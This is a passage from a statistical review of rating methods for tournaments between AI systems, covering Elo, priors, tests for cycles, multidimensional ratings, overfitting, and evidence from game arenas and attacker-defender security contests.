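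The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption built into the fit that extreme ratings are unlikely. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to penalising large ratings. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* uses a prior equivalent to giving each player two imaginary matches against an average opponent, one won and one lost. With this prior, after A beats B five times in a row, A's predicted chance of beating B is 90%, a lead of 382 points. The scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues describe uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which gives 84% for the same five matches. After 50 straight wins, the predictions are 98% and 97% respectively. The exact ratings of unbeaten defenders depend as much on the prior as on the defenders, so an organiser should name the prior alongside them.

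Attackers and defenders need some extra care here. A prior that pulls every rating towards the same value also pulls the gap between the two roles towards zero. If attacks rarely succeed, it will make attackers look closer to defenders than they are. Adding a separate term for the gap avoids this:

log-odds = m + a_i − d_j

The attackers' ratings now average zero, as do the defenders', and the prior applies to both sets of ratings but not to m. If no attack in the table succeeded, m would be infinite, and the organiser could give only an upper limit on the attack success rate, such as the one from the Wilson interval.

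A prior also produces ratings for groups that have never played each other, but the comparison between those groups comes entirely from the prior. Match-by-match updating also hides the problem. The three holders that never lost in the negotiation tournament have ordinary-looking ratings of 1704 to 1714, but these would have kept rising if the games had continued.

### Wrong predictions without a cycle

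Elo can fit results poorly even when they contain no cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but no set of Elo ratings matches all three rates. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 points and a 52% rate to a lead of 14, so A should lead C by 49 points and win 57% of the time. A maximum-likelihood fit to all three rates predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, still well short of 90%.

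*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) distinguishes transitive games from additive ones. Elo requires a game to be additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Every additive game is transitive, but many transitive games are not additive.

Elo can rank a player below one that it usually beats. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its matches against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins 70% of its matches overall and player 1 only 55%. Elo then ranks players by their total wins, so player 2 comes first even though player 1 usually beats both opponents. This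 order is wrong for someone who wants to know which of the two would win a match between them, but sensible for someone who expects to face player 2's range of opponents.

The equivalent failure in a separate-role tournament is common when attacks are difficult. If every rate in the invented table were a tenth as large, which removes the cycle, the fitted rates against D1 and D2 would be 6.6% and 5.4% for A1, and 4.4% and 3.6% for A2. Elo would predict the right favourite in all four pairings but still rate A1 as the better attacker against D2, where A2 succeeds twice as often (6% to 3%). Correcting this kind of error requires extra numbers per competitor, which later sections introduce.

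### What near-copies do to averages and ratings

A clone is an entrant that performs the same or nearly the same as another. Lanctot and colleagues point out that clones can enter deliberately or because developers are testing several versions of one system. In the invented table, A1 succeeds 60% of the time on average and A2 40%. Adding a copy of A1 raises the average attack success rate from 50% to 53.3%, while adding a copy of A2 instead lowers it to 46.7%. Attackers appear to be ahead in the first case and behind in the second, although nobody has built a new attack or defence.

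Ratings move in the same direction. The mean attacker rating starts equal to the mean defender rating, then moves 25 points ahead with the extra A1 or 24 points behind with the extra A2. The extra A2 also reverses the order of the defenders. Originally D2 is the better defender, allowing 45% of attacks to succeed against 55% for D1. With two copies of A2, D2 allows 50% and D1 allows 43.3%, so D1 ranks first. A team that enters D1 could therefore improve its rank by persuading someone to submit another attacker like A2.

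Clones can also make predictions worse. In the three-agent example of Lanctot and colleagues, ten copies of B reduce Elo's prediction for A against C from 78% to about 63%, while the true figure stays at 90%. Most of the data now come from close matches against B, so the fit becomes more accurate for those matches and less accurate for A against C.

If the true log-odds were additive, adding a clone would not change the rating difference between any two existing competitors, but it would still shift its group's average rating and therefore the net advantage. Clone-proof ratings, which come from equilibrium calculations, avoid both kinds of change. An organiser who keeps to Elo can limit the effect of clones by grouping entrants that share a base model and giving each group the weight of one entrant, but has to decide how similar two systems must be to count as one. This can be hard. Sadab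 and colleagues' tournament included Qwen3-8B, which won 90% of its games as holder, and a version fine-tuned for persuasion, which won 14%. Grouping them by base model would have merged two of the most different defenders in the tournament.

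## Measuring what a single rating misses

The ratings that best fit the invented table give a plausible ranking but the wrong favourite in two of the four pairings. An organiser can detect such failures by checking whether the log-odds add up as the ratings require, and can then measure how much the ratings miss. Adding more numbers for each entrant can capture some of what is missed, but a small tournament seldom has enough matches to estimate them well.

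### A test for every two-by-two block

Take two attackers and two defenders, and write L11 for the log-odds that A1 beats D1, L12 for A1 against D2, L21 for A2 against D1 and L22 for A2 against D2. If one rating per entrant explains these results, then

L11 − L12 − L21 + L22 = 0

Each term is an attacker's rating minus a defender's. Every rating enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero in every block of a separate-role table, some set of ratings reproduces the whole table exactly. Checking the blocks that include one chosen cell is enough. In a five-by-five table, that is 16 of the 100 blocks.

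For the invented table, the sum is 2.197 + 0.847 + 1.386 + 0.405, or about 4.84, which is 840 Elo points. This is the size of the contradiction found earlier, where A1's results put D2 529 points above D1 and A2's results put D2 311 points below D1.

In any real tournament, chance keeps the sum from being exactly zero. To estimate its standard error, add 1/wins + 1/losses over the four cells and take the square root of the total. With 30 matches per cell and recorded win rates equal to the true ones, the standard error is roughly 0.94, so 4.84 is about five standard errors from zero. A cell with no wins or no losses has infinite log-odds, so people commonly add half a win and half a loss to every cell.

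The test works even without a cycle. If every rate in the invented table were a tenth as large, there would be no cycle, but the sum would still be 2.30. It would be harder to distinguish that sum from zero, because rare successes carry little information. Even with 100 matches per cell, the standard error would be 1.07, so the sum would be only just over two standard errors from zero.

### Ratings and matchup effects in the invented table

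To measure the matchup effects, the organiser can split each log-odds into four parts. The first is the average over the whole table. The second is the attacker's average minus the overall average, and the third is the average of the defender's column minus the overall average. The fourth, the matchup effect, is what remains. Balduzzi and colleagues split AI agents' scores on tasks in the same way, into the agent's average skill, the task's average difficulty and a remainder.

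| Pairing | Log-odds | Overall average | Attacker part | Defender part | Matchup effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | +0.58 | +0.31 | +1.21 |
| A1 against D2 | −0.85 | 0.09 | +0.58 | −0.31 | −1.21 |
| A2 against D1 | −1.39 | 0.09 | −0.58 | +0.31 | −1.21 |
| A2 against D2 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.58 | −0.31 | +1.21 |

Each matchup effect has a size of 1.21, a quarter of 4.84, and the signs alternate across the table. An effect of +1.21 multiplies the attacker's odds by about 3.4, and one of −1.21 divides them by the same factor. Matchup effects account for 77% of the variation in the table, measured by sums of squares, and differences between attackers and between defenders account for the rest.

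The overall average log-odds of 0.09 puts attackers ahead by about 16 Elo points. The maximum-likelihood fit to the same table gave a gap of zero, and the average attack success rate is exactly 50%. The methods disagree because A1's 90% against D1 counts for more in an average of log-odds than in an average of success rates. If the log-odds were additive, averaging and maximum likelihood would give the same ratings and gap. Here they would disagree even with unlimited matches, and an organiser could name either side as the leader, or neither, by choosing a method. With 30 matches per cell, chance also adds a margin of error of about 80 Elo points either way.

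### Trios in a both-role tournament

When a both-role tournament reports one overall winner per match, any three entrants can form a loop, and the test uses trios instead of blocks. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce every win probability exactly if and only if, for every trio,

log-odds that i beats j + log-odds that j beats k + log-odds that k beats i = 0

This sum is called the curl, a term from the mathematics of flows, where it measures circulation. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time. (Certain wins would have infinite log-odds.) Each term is the log-odds of a 90% win, ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the curl is 6.59.

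*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* gives an equivalent condition without logarithms. If each pair in a trio plays once, a cycle must be equally likely in both directions. In the 90% version of rock-paper-scissors, the usual cycle has a probability of 72.9% and the reverse cycle 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to the four-step cycle in the invented table, which has a probability of 30.24% in one direction and 0.24% in the other. The ratio is 126, and its natural logarithm is 4.84.

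The Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds of every pairing into a rating part and a cyclic part. An entrant's rating is its average log-odds against all entrants, including itself, where the log-odds are zero. The rating part of a pairing is the difference between the two entrants' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. In rock-paper-scissors, each move has one favourable and one unfavourable pairing, so all three ratings are zero and the whole result is cyclic.

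The "cyclic part" is misleadingly named, because it can be large when there is no cycle. In the earlier example where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%, the curl is 0.20 + 0.08 − 2.20, or −1.92. Hamilton and colleagues give a subtler example with three players who can choose only rock or scissors. One plays rock 90% of the time, one 50% and one 10%. Playing rock more often is always better, so the order is clear. If a coin toss settles ties, the first player beats the second 70% of the time and the second beats the third 70%. The first beats the third 90% of the time, but ratings that fitted the two 70% results would predict about 84%.

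Hamilton and colleagues measure the failure with a single number. They add 1 to the size of the cyclic part and 1 to the size of the rating part, then divide the first by the second. Size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is about 0.3 for the rock-or-scissors players and 6.4 for the 90% version of rock-paper-scissors. They treat results with a ratio above 1 as effectively intransitive. In their simulations, the ratio gave a clear indication early but took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle close to its true value.

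Most of the noise ends up in the cyclic part. Twelve entrants form 66 pairings, but their ratings can account for only 11 independent differences, which leaves 55 for the cyclic part. If all entrants were equal and every pair played equally often, about five-sixths of the squared variation would look cyclic, even though all of it would be noise.

In a separate-role table, where the shortest loop has four steps, the two-by-two sum is the curl around that loop.

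### What a cycle in the net results proves

Suppose the organiser of a both-role tournament has recorded X's attack on Y and Y's attack on X separately, and the role ratings fit both perfectly. X's log-odds are a_X − d_Y and Y's are a_Y − d_X, so the difference between them is

(a_X − d_Y) − (a_Y − d_X) = (a_X + d_X) − (a_Y + d_Y)

The entrant with the larger total of attack and defence ratings, a + d, therefore succeeds more often when the two attack each other. Each entrant has only one such total, so the net results cannot form a cycle. If an entrant wins a match when its attack succeeds and the other's fails, and the two attacks are independent, then X's total minus its opponent's is also the log-odds that X wins a match that is not drawn. Elo would then fit those matches perfectly, with a + d as the rating.

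A real cycle in the net results proves that matchup effects exist, provided that the result depends only on the two attacks. CyberArena's match score also counts how well each entrant's service kept working, so a cycle there could have another cause.

The absence of a cycle proves much less, because matchup effects can exist without producing one. Suppose every entrant succeeds in 30% of its attacks on unrelated systems but 60% of its attacks on systems that share its base model. This effect is strong, but it helps both sides of a match equally, so it cancels in the net result. Other matchup effects may not cancel but may be too small to outweigh the difference in a + d. The separate attack results would show both kinds.

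With three entrants and no self-play, the organiser can run only the trio test on the differences between the two attacks. The two-by-two test needs a complete block, which the six recorded cells don't contain. With four or more entrants, the organiser can also run the two-by-two test, using two entrants' attacks on two others.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced multidimensional Elo, or mElo, to predict the cyclic part as well as the rating part. In its simplest version each entrant i has a rating r_i and two more numbers, x_i and y_i:

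log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j

An entrant's x and y can be plotted as a point on a map. The added term is zero when two entrants lie on the same line through the centre, and grows as their directions approach a right angle. Swapping i and j reverses its sign, so the two chances of winning still add up to 100%. Rock, paper and scissors fit at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre, where each has an advantage over one neighbour and an equal disadvantage against the other. If the corners are 1.59 units from the centre, each entrant beats its weaker neighbour 90% of the time.

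After each match, the ratings change as in ordinary Elo, by a multiple of the error (the result minus the predicted chance), except that the prediction comes from the longer formula. For entrant i, x_i changes by a smaller multiple of the error times y_j, and y_i changes by the same multiple times −x_j. For entrant j, x_j changes by that multiple times −y_i, and y_j by that multiple times x_i.

The code from Balduzzi and colleagues updates the ratings with a multiplier 16 times as large as the one for the extra numbers, x and y. These extra numbers have to start at small random values, because if they all start at zero, they never change.

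Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo, and Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle. An AlphaGo version with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. mElo predicted the right one in all three, with probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%. But mElo used three numbers for each program, 24 in all, to describe 28 pairings, so its close fit is weak evidence that it would predict the results of a new pairing.

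A separate-role table needs only one extra number per entrant:

log-odds = m + a_i − d_j + u_i·v_j

Here u_i belongs to the attacker and v_j to the defender. For the invented table, u is 1.10 for A1 and −1.10 for A2, while v is 1.10 for D1 and −1.10 for D2. Their product is +1.21 when A1 faces D1 or A2 faces D2, and −1.21 for the other two pairings, so the formula returns 90%, 30%, 20% and 60% exactly. For larger tables, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition finds the products closest to the matchup effects. The values of u and v have no predefined meaning. Only the match records can show whether, for example, attackers with high u rely on disguised code and defenders with high v miss it.

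### Disc, blade-chest and ordinal potential ratings

Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers per entrant instead of mElo's three, by dropping the separate rating and keeping only x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j. They prove that this formula, which they call a disc game, gives either a complete order or a cycle through all the players, apart from borderline cases. There is a cycle if the players' positions surround the centre of the map. Otherwise the two numbers can be rewritten as a strength s and a positive consistency c:

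log-odds that i beats j = c_i·c_j·(s_i − s_j)

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. In the earlier example, Elo ranks player 1 below player 2, even though player 1 narrowly beats both of its opponents. The disc rating corrects this by giving player 1 the highest strength and a low consistency.

Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016. Each entrant has two lists of numbers, a blade and a chest, which *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) likens to offence and defence. In one version, entrant i's advantage over entrant j is the match between i's blade and j's chest minus the match between j's blade and i's chest, plus the difference in their ordinary ratings. Another version uses the distances between blades and chests. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*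 (2021) explains that this version can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest and paper's blade at rock's chest. It is unclear how long the lists should be, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that researchers had established very little about this.

Net results cannot identify a blade as attacking skill, although the name suggests it. In the first version, swapping each entrant's blade and chest and then reversing the sign of all the blades leaves every prediction unchanged. An organiser can avoid this problem by recording the two attacks separately, because u then describes attacks and v describes defences by construction.

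Ordinal potential ratings reproduce only which entrant is favoured in each pairing, not by how much. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that if no pairing is exactly even, a tournament is transitive if and only if some set of ratings puts the favourite higher in every pairing. One way to find such ratings is to compress the win rates before fitting Elo, so that a narrow advantage counts almost as much as a wide one. Entrants in the same cycle share a rating. Among 20 versions of AlphaStar, an AI that plays *StarCraft II*, the method found nine levels: seven versions in a clear order, 12 tied in one cycle, and one that lost to all the others.

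| Method | Numbers per entrant | Can represent a cycle | Predicts success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1 | No | Yes |
| Disc rating | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| mElo, simplest version | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Blade-chest, lists of length k | 2k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinal potential | 1 | Only as a tie | No |

Vadori and Savani also add cyclic terms to the potential to recover the results within cycles. On nine games with 50 to 100 programs each, their full method correctly identified the favourite in 95% to 99% of pairings, compared with 91% to 99% for mElo and 71% to 93% for Elo.

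The potential alone gives little information about the invented table, because all four entrants belong to one cycle and therefore tie. If every success rate were a tenth as large, both defenders would be favourites against both attackers, and any ratings that placed the defenders above the attackers would fit. Those ratings might not show which attacker is better overall, or which is better against a particular defender. When attacks rarely succeed, organisers need a method that uses the size of the success rates.

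### How extra numbers overfit

A model overfits when it fits chance results as if they were lasting features of the competitors. The formula that reproduced the invented table would have reproduced any other two-by-two table just as well, even one filled by coin tosses, because the ratings can already fit three of the four cells and the extra numbers fit the fourth.

A five-by-five table is harder for a model to fit exactly than a smaller one. Ratings and the overall average describe its 25 cells with nine independent quantities. Adding one number per entrant raises this to 16, two to 21, three to 24 and four to 25, which is enough to reproduce the table exactly. This flexibility can make predictions worse. When Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in various games and predicted them from the rest, models with more numbers per entrant did worse on two games whose results were pure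 random noise.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) examined the trade-off on records of real matches. They predicted each game from earlier ones and scored the predictions by log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result). A lower loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. In renju, tennis, Scrabble and *StarCraft*, where players averaged 39 to 201 games, Elo beat a multidimensional version every time (0.624 against 0.637 in tennis). Using each pair's past win rate did worst. Tang and colleagues divide the loss into the error of the best ratings available in hindsight and the extra error from having to learn them. Using more numbers per player reduces the first and increases the second, so it helps only once there are enough games.

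Having many games per pair does not guarantee that the multidimensional version will do better than Elo. It did better on records of the card game Hearthstone, which covered 27 types of deck with about 178 games per pair (0.685 against 0.690, where lower is better). But Elo was slightly ahead (0.6607 against 0.6611) on LLM Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models and each pair of models had about 181 votes. The Nova challenge, with 200 conversations per pairing, has about as much data per pair as these two. CyberArena, with 78 matches per entrant, is closer to the sports in which Elo did better.

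Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, limit overfitting by capping the overall size and complexity of the log-odds. They fit the model to half of the match records, use another 20% to choose the cap, and keep 30% for the final test. Their model predicted the winner in 65.2% of professional tennis test matches, slightly below the 65.8% for ordinary ratings. On *StarCraft II* it reached 76.6%, against 71.3% for ordinary ratings. This conflicts with the *StarCraft* result of Tang and colleagues, although both teams took their records from the same website, possibly because Lee and Chen fitted all the matches together and tuned the cap, while Tang and colleagues updated their numbers game by game. An organiser with a fixed set of AI systems can also fit all the matches together and tune the cap.

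### Predicting pairings left out of the fit

The most direct check is to hide every match from some pairings, fit each model to the rest and compare the log loss on the hidden matches. Hiding a few matches from every pairing tests only whether the recorded rates are repeatable, and a model that copies those rates can pass. In a both-role tournament that reports net results, "X against Y" and "Y against X" are the same pairing and must be hidden together.

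In a five-by-five table, the organiser can hide five cells at a time, one from each row and column, and fit each model to the other 20. Five rounds can hide every cell once. Twenty cells are enough to estimate the nine quantities in a ratings model, but barely enough for a larger model with 16. If the larger model predicts the hidden cells worse, the matchup effects may still be real but too irregular or too poorly measured to capture with one extra number for each attacker and defender. In that case, the results table is a better guide to an individual pairing than either model.

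This check on the extra numbers does not work for a two-by-two table. With one cell hidden, ratings alone fit the other three exactly, so there is nothing left to estimate a matchup effect from.

### Testing whether ratings are enough

A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the ratings fit the results worse than chance alone would explain. The organiser calculates how probable the recorded results are under the fitted ratings, then how probable they are with a separate success rate for every cell. The test statistic is twice the difference between the natural logarithms of these two probabilities. If the ratings are adequate and the table is large enough, it follows a chi-square distribution with (attackers − 1) × (defenders − 1) degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for a two-by-two table and 26.3 for a five-by-five table.

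For the invented table, the statistic is about 1.12 times the number of matches per cell if the recorded rates equal the true ones. Ten matches per cell give 11.2, well above the threshold, whereas a hundred were barely enough to establish the weakest link of the cycle. If every rate were a tenth as large, the organiser would need about 150 matches per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

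This version needs several matches in every cell. For sparser records, Tang and colleagues split the matches at random into two halves and fit ratings to the first. They then fit the second half twice, once with ordinary ratings and once with the first half's ratings as extra inputs. If Elo's assumptions hold, the extra inputs should improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected those assumptions for all eight of their datasets, including several where Elo predicted better than the multidimensional version. A statistically significant misfit can therefore be too small, or too hard to learn, to matter for prediction.

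The choice of inputs also affects the test's result. The first version failed to reject Elo's assumptions for LLM Arena and Hearthstone, and Tang and colleagues obtained their rejections with different inputs. An organiser should choose the inputs before seeing the results, because trying several until one leads to a rejection makes false alarms more likely.

### Simulating the tournament

When cells are small or attacks rarely succeed, the chi-square thresholds become unreliable, and the organiser can use a parametric bootstrap instead. The organiser treats the fitted ratings as true, simulates the whole tournament perhaps 1,000 times on the same schedule, and refits the ratings and recalculates the statistic each time. If the statistic from the real tournament exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the organiser rejects the ratings at the 5% level. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce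 Model* (2024) sets its test's threshold by repeated simulation and offers shuffling the recorded results as an alternative.

Simulation also corrects for searching a table and picking out its most extreme block. The organiser records the largest two-by-two sum, relative to its standard error, in each simulated tournament and compares the real tournament's maximum with these values. The resulting threshold accounts for the 100 two-by-two blocks in a five-by-five table and for the cycles that chance produces among equal competitors.

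The organiser can instead resample the real matches to put an interval around a matchup effect. Each resample draws as many matches from each cell as the cell contains, allowing repeats, and the middle 95% of the recalculated effects forms the interval. This assumes that matches are independent. If an attacker carries hints between rounds, as in the ACEA arena, the organiser should resample whole runs, because resampling single rounds would make the interval too narrow. The likelihood-ratio test also assumes independence, so linked rounds can make it reject adequate ratings.

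## Cycles among game-playing programs

Games provide the richest data on how often cycles occur, because a program can easily play thousands of matches against hundreds of opponents. Researchers have found many cycles in these data, mostly among players of intermediate strength. There is less evidence on language models. Their rankings change a great deal from game to game, but the largest evaluation did not test for cycles.

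### Many cycles in the middle, few at the ends

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues studied strategies for nine two-player games, including tic-tac-toe, Go and *StarCraft II*, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They proposed that the strategies of such a game form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength form cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

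One measure of the width is the number of three-way cycles that each strategy belongs to. The other, Nash clustering, sorts strategies into layers. It finds an equilibrium mix of all the strategies, puts the strategies in that mix into the first layer, then repeats the process with the rest. If the strategies have a strict order of strength, each layer contains one strategy, whereas rock, paper and scissors all land in the same layer. In the real games, the layers were small at the top, larger in the middle and small again at the bottom.

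The proposed reason is that there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own weaknesses, but few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to almost everyone. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long games must contain enormous cycles. Two players can use their opening moves, before anything is decided, to signal which strategy each is following. They can then follow a fixed list of which strategy should beat which, with one player letting the other win, and the list can contain any cycle. By this argument, Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. A perfect player cannot be part of such a cycle because it never lets anyone win. The cycles exist, but nobody would enter most of these strategies in a tournament.

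Games like Go have too many strategies to list, so the measured shape depends on which ones the researchers sample. Czarnecki and colleagues generated many of theirs with standard search programs, varying the amount of search and the random choices. Programs built on other principles might have formed more or fewer cycles at the same level of strength.

The shape is partly a result of arithmetic. A player belongs to a three-way cycle only if it beats one of the other two players and loses to the other, so it can belong to no more cycles than its wins multiplied by its losses. With 100 opponents, a player that beats 50 of them can belong to at most 2,500 cycles, one that beats 95 to at most 475, and one that beats them all to none. Counts of cycles per player will therefore tend to peak in the middle even if chance decides the results there. Nash clustering gives stronger evidence, because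 if coin tosses decided every pairing, about half of the players would land in the first layer on average, and the shape would be widest at its upper end rather than in the middle.

### Human chess and tables of game results

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion games people played on the chess sites Lichess and FICS. Both measures again found a spinning-top shape. Players also found it harder to raise their ratings at the levels where cycles were most common, although they may have got stuck there for other reasons.

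These data avoid the problem of artificial strategies, since people chose how to play. But most pairs of people on such large sites have never played each other, so there is no full table of results from which to count cycles directly. The number of cycles found depends on how researchers group the players and handle the missing pairings.

Bertrand and colleagues tested how well ratings predict results in tables from real games, and their disc ratings did significantly better than Elo. This does not show how common cycles are, because disc ratings can also predict results better than Elo when there are no cycles.

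In the nine games Vadori and Savani studied, Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in 7% to 29% of pairings. Reversing those results would remove every cycle, because every pairing would then agree with the Elo order. An organiser would therefore have to reverse at most that share of results, and possibly a much smaller one, because Elo does not always find the order that requires the fewest reversals.

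### Language models in ten games

The Game Arena evaluation of November 2026 covers 39 language models and 147,015 matches. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall. It is first in six of the nine games it played and second in two, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines on a grid to close off squares. A different model leads each of the other four games.

Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings were almost equal in an earlier release. In checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 matches, drew one and lost 13. It lost all eight chess matches, lost at poker by 118 to 82, and won two of 22 bargaining matches while losing eight. Except in chess, the model that did better in a game wrote about two to three times as much reasoning per turn as the other. Some of the difference between games may therefore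 come from how much effort each model put in.

The overall order hardly depends on how the organisers combine the games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, and at most 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. But combining the games shrinks the average gap between two models from 235 Elo points within a game to 92 on the overall scale, because leads in some games cancel deficits in others.

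This cancellation also makes the overall rating depend on the schedule. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and added it back, letting the scheduler concentrate on close matches. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings, although their strength in each game had not changed. The shortfall remained when expected scores replaced random results, so chance did not cause it.

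Plomecka and colleagues did not test for cycles, and their scheduler could hide some. In the simulation, 98% of pairings with a rating gap of at least 400 points in a game stopped after two matches. A model that could beat a much higher-rated opponent 60% of the time would still lose both matches 16% of the time, and the scheduler would probably not pair them again.

The complete chess tournament that Plomecka and colleagues used to check the scheduler would be a better place to look for cycles, because every pair of models played 40 times. Their check tested whether fewer matches give the same order, not whether individual pairings follow that order. Cycles may be more likely in bargaining than in chess, because only 317 points separate the best and worst models in bargaining.

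### A cycle made from three orderly games

The Game Arena ratings imply that cycles can appear when organisers combine games, even if there are none within any game. These are the ratings of three models in three of the games, rounded to the nearest point:

| Model | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 974 | 187 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 878 | 417 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 1162 | 375 |

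The order of the three models is clear in each column because their 95% intervals do not overlap. Suppose two models play one match of each game, and whichever wins at least two of the three matches wins the contest. If there are no draws, the ratings predict that Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.6 Sol 56% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 59% of the time, and Opus 5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro 57% of the time.

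Voting theorists call this effect Condorcet's paradox. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Here each game corresponds to a voter. An organiser who finds a cycle in combined results should therefore check each game separately before concluding that one competitor's style of play defeats another's.

### Programs written by language models

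*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had language models write game-playing programs instead of playing the games directly. Each tournament paired two models for 15 rounds. In each round, the models edited their programs, which then competed, usually in 1,000 simulated games. Every pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each of six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but fourth in poker, and three models each led at least one arena. GPT-5 mini's results varied the most. It ranked second in poker and in BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, but last in Core War, where programs fight for control of shared computer memory. Its rating was 1429 in poker and 926 in Core War, each with a margin of about 50 points.

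Yang and colleagues checked their overall ranking by resampling the tournaments and refitting the ratings, and about 98% of pairs kept their order. This is good evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but it does not test for cycles.

Each arena has too few tournaments to establish many cycles. A model that wins six of its ten tournaments against an opponent has a Wilson interval of 31% to 83% for its win rate. Counting each tournament's 15 rounds separately would not help much, because the rounds are not independent. Pooling the arenas gives 60 tournaments per pair, but any cycle in the pooled results could be caused by combining the games.

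### Counting cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for “Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games”*, counted cycles among small programs rather than general language models. Their main tournament had 54 programs playing rock-paper-scissors, ranging from one that chose at random to neural networks that learned to predict the opponent's next move. Each program played every other in both directions for 500 rounds, and the tournament ran ten times.

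The cycle count comes from a smaller tournament of 19 programs, which used 18 different methods. Deng and colleagues found 177 three-way cycles among the 816 possible trios of methods, fewer than the 204 or so expected if coin tosses had decided each pairing. They counted a method as beating another if its average score was above zero, however small the margin, and did not test whether the margins could be due to chance.

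No program can gain a lasting advantage over the random player, which chooses each move with equal probability, so chance alone decides which programs "beat" it. The random player belongs to 136 of the trios, and about 34 of those should form cycles by chance.

The strongest cycle, which involves three programs, is probably real. The first program counts how often its opponent uses each move. It beats the second, which does the same but restarts the count when the opponent's habits seem to change. The second beats the third, which predicts each move from the previous one, and the third beats the first. The smallest of the three margins is 37 points per 500-round match, where winning a round adds a point and losing one subtracts a point. If wins, draws and losses were equally likely and rounds were independent, the average over ten runs would have a standard error of about 6 points.

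The results come from a single game, but the rankings still differed between groups of opponents. The same 18 methods appeared in the large and small tournaments, yet the correlation between their two rankings was only 0.65. One reinforcement-learning method finished far ahead in the small tournament, but its three versions finished seventh to ninth in the large one. Since the game was chosen for its cycles, these results are a poor guide to how common cycles are elsewhere.

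### From games to security contests

In these games, both players usually have similar tasks, and the result depends on many decisions, so an all-round player can often recover from one bad move. In a security match, the attacker may need only one weakness the defender overlooked, so a defender that is strong on average can still lose reliably to a particular attacker.

Suppose there are five kinds of weakness. Defender D1 has fixed only the first four, and defender D2 has fixed only the fifth. Attacker A1 can exploit only the first four, and attacker A2 can exploit only the fifth. A1 beats D2, D2 beats A2, A2 beats D1, and D1 beats A1. These results form a four-step cycle, even though D1 has fixed four times as many kinds of weakness as D2 and A1 can exploit four times as many as A2.

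A perfect defender would stop both attackers and belong to no cycle, so the narrow upper end of the spinning top should also exist in security. It may be harder to reach, however, because a defender that has fixed 99 of 100 kinds of weakness can still be part of a cycle if one attacker specialises in the last.

Such cycles depend on how much the competitors' skills overlap. In this simple model, a cycle requires two attackers that can each exploit something the other cannot. If the stronger attacker can always do everything the weaker one can, it beats every defender the weaker one beats, and no cycle is possible. Cycles are also impossible if the better defender has always fixed everything the worse one has. Models trained on similar data may well learn the same common attacks first, which would make cycles rarer. A specialised tool or an unusual training method would make them more likely.

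An organiser can check this by recording which kind of weakness decided each match. One rating per attacker may be adequate if every attacker succeeds through the same few kinds. Otherwise, the organiser should report success rates for each kind as well as the total, because a defender's average can hide a failure as complete as Gemini 4 Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes.

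## What attacker-defender tournaments of 2025 and 2026 found

Security tournaments between AI systems are much smaller than tournaments between game-playing programs, so they give less direct evidence about cycles. A single ranking usually fits their pooled results fairly well, but strong reversals appear when the results are separated by task or type of attack.

### How CyberArena rates attack and defence

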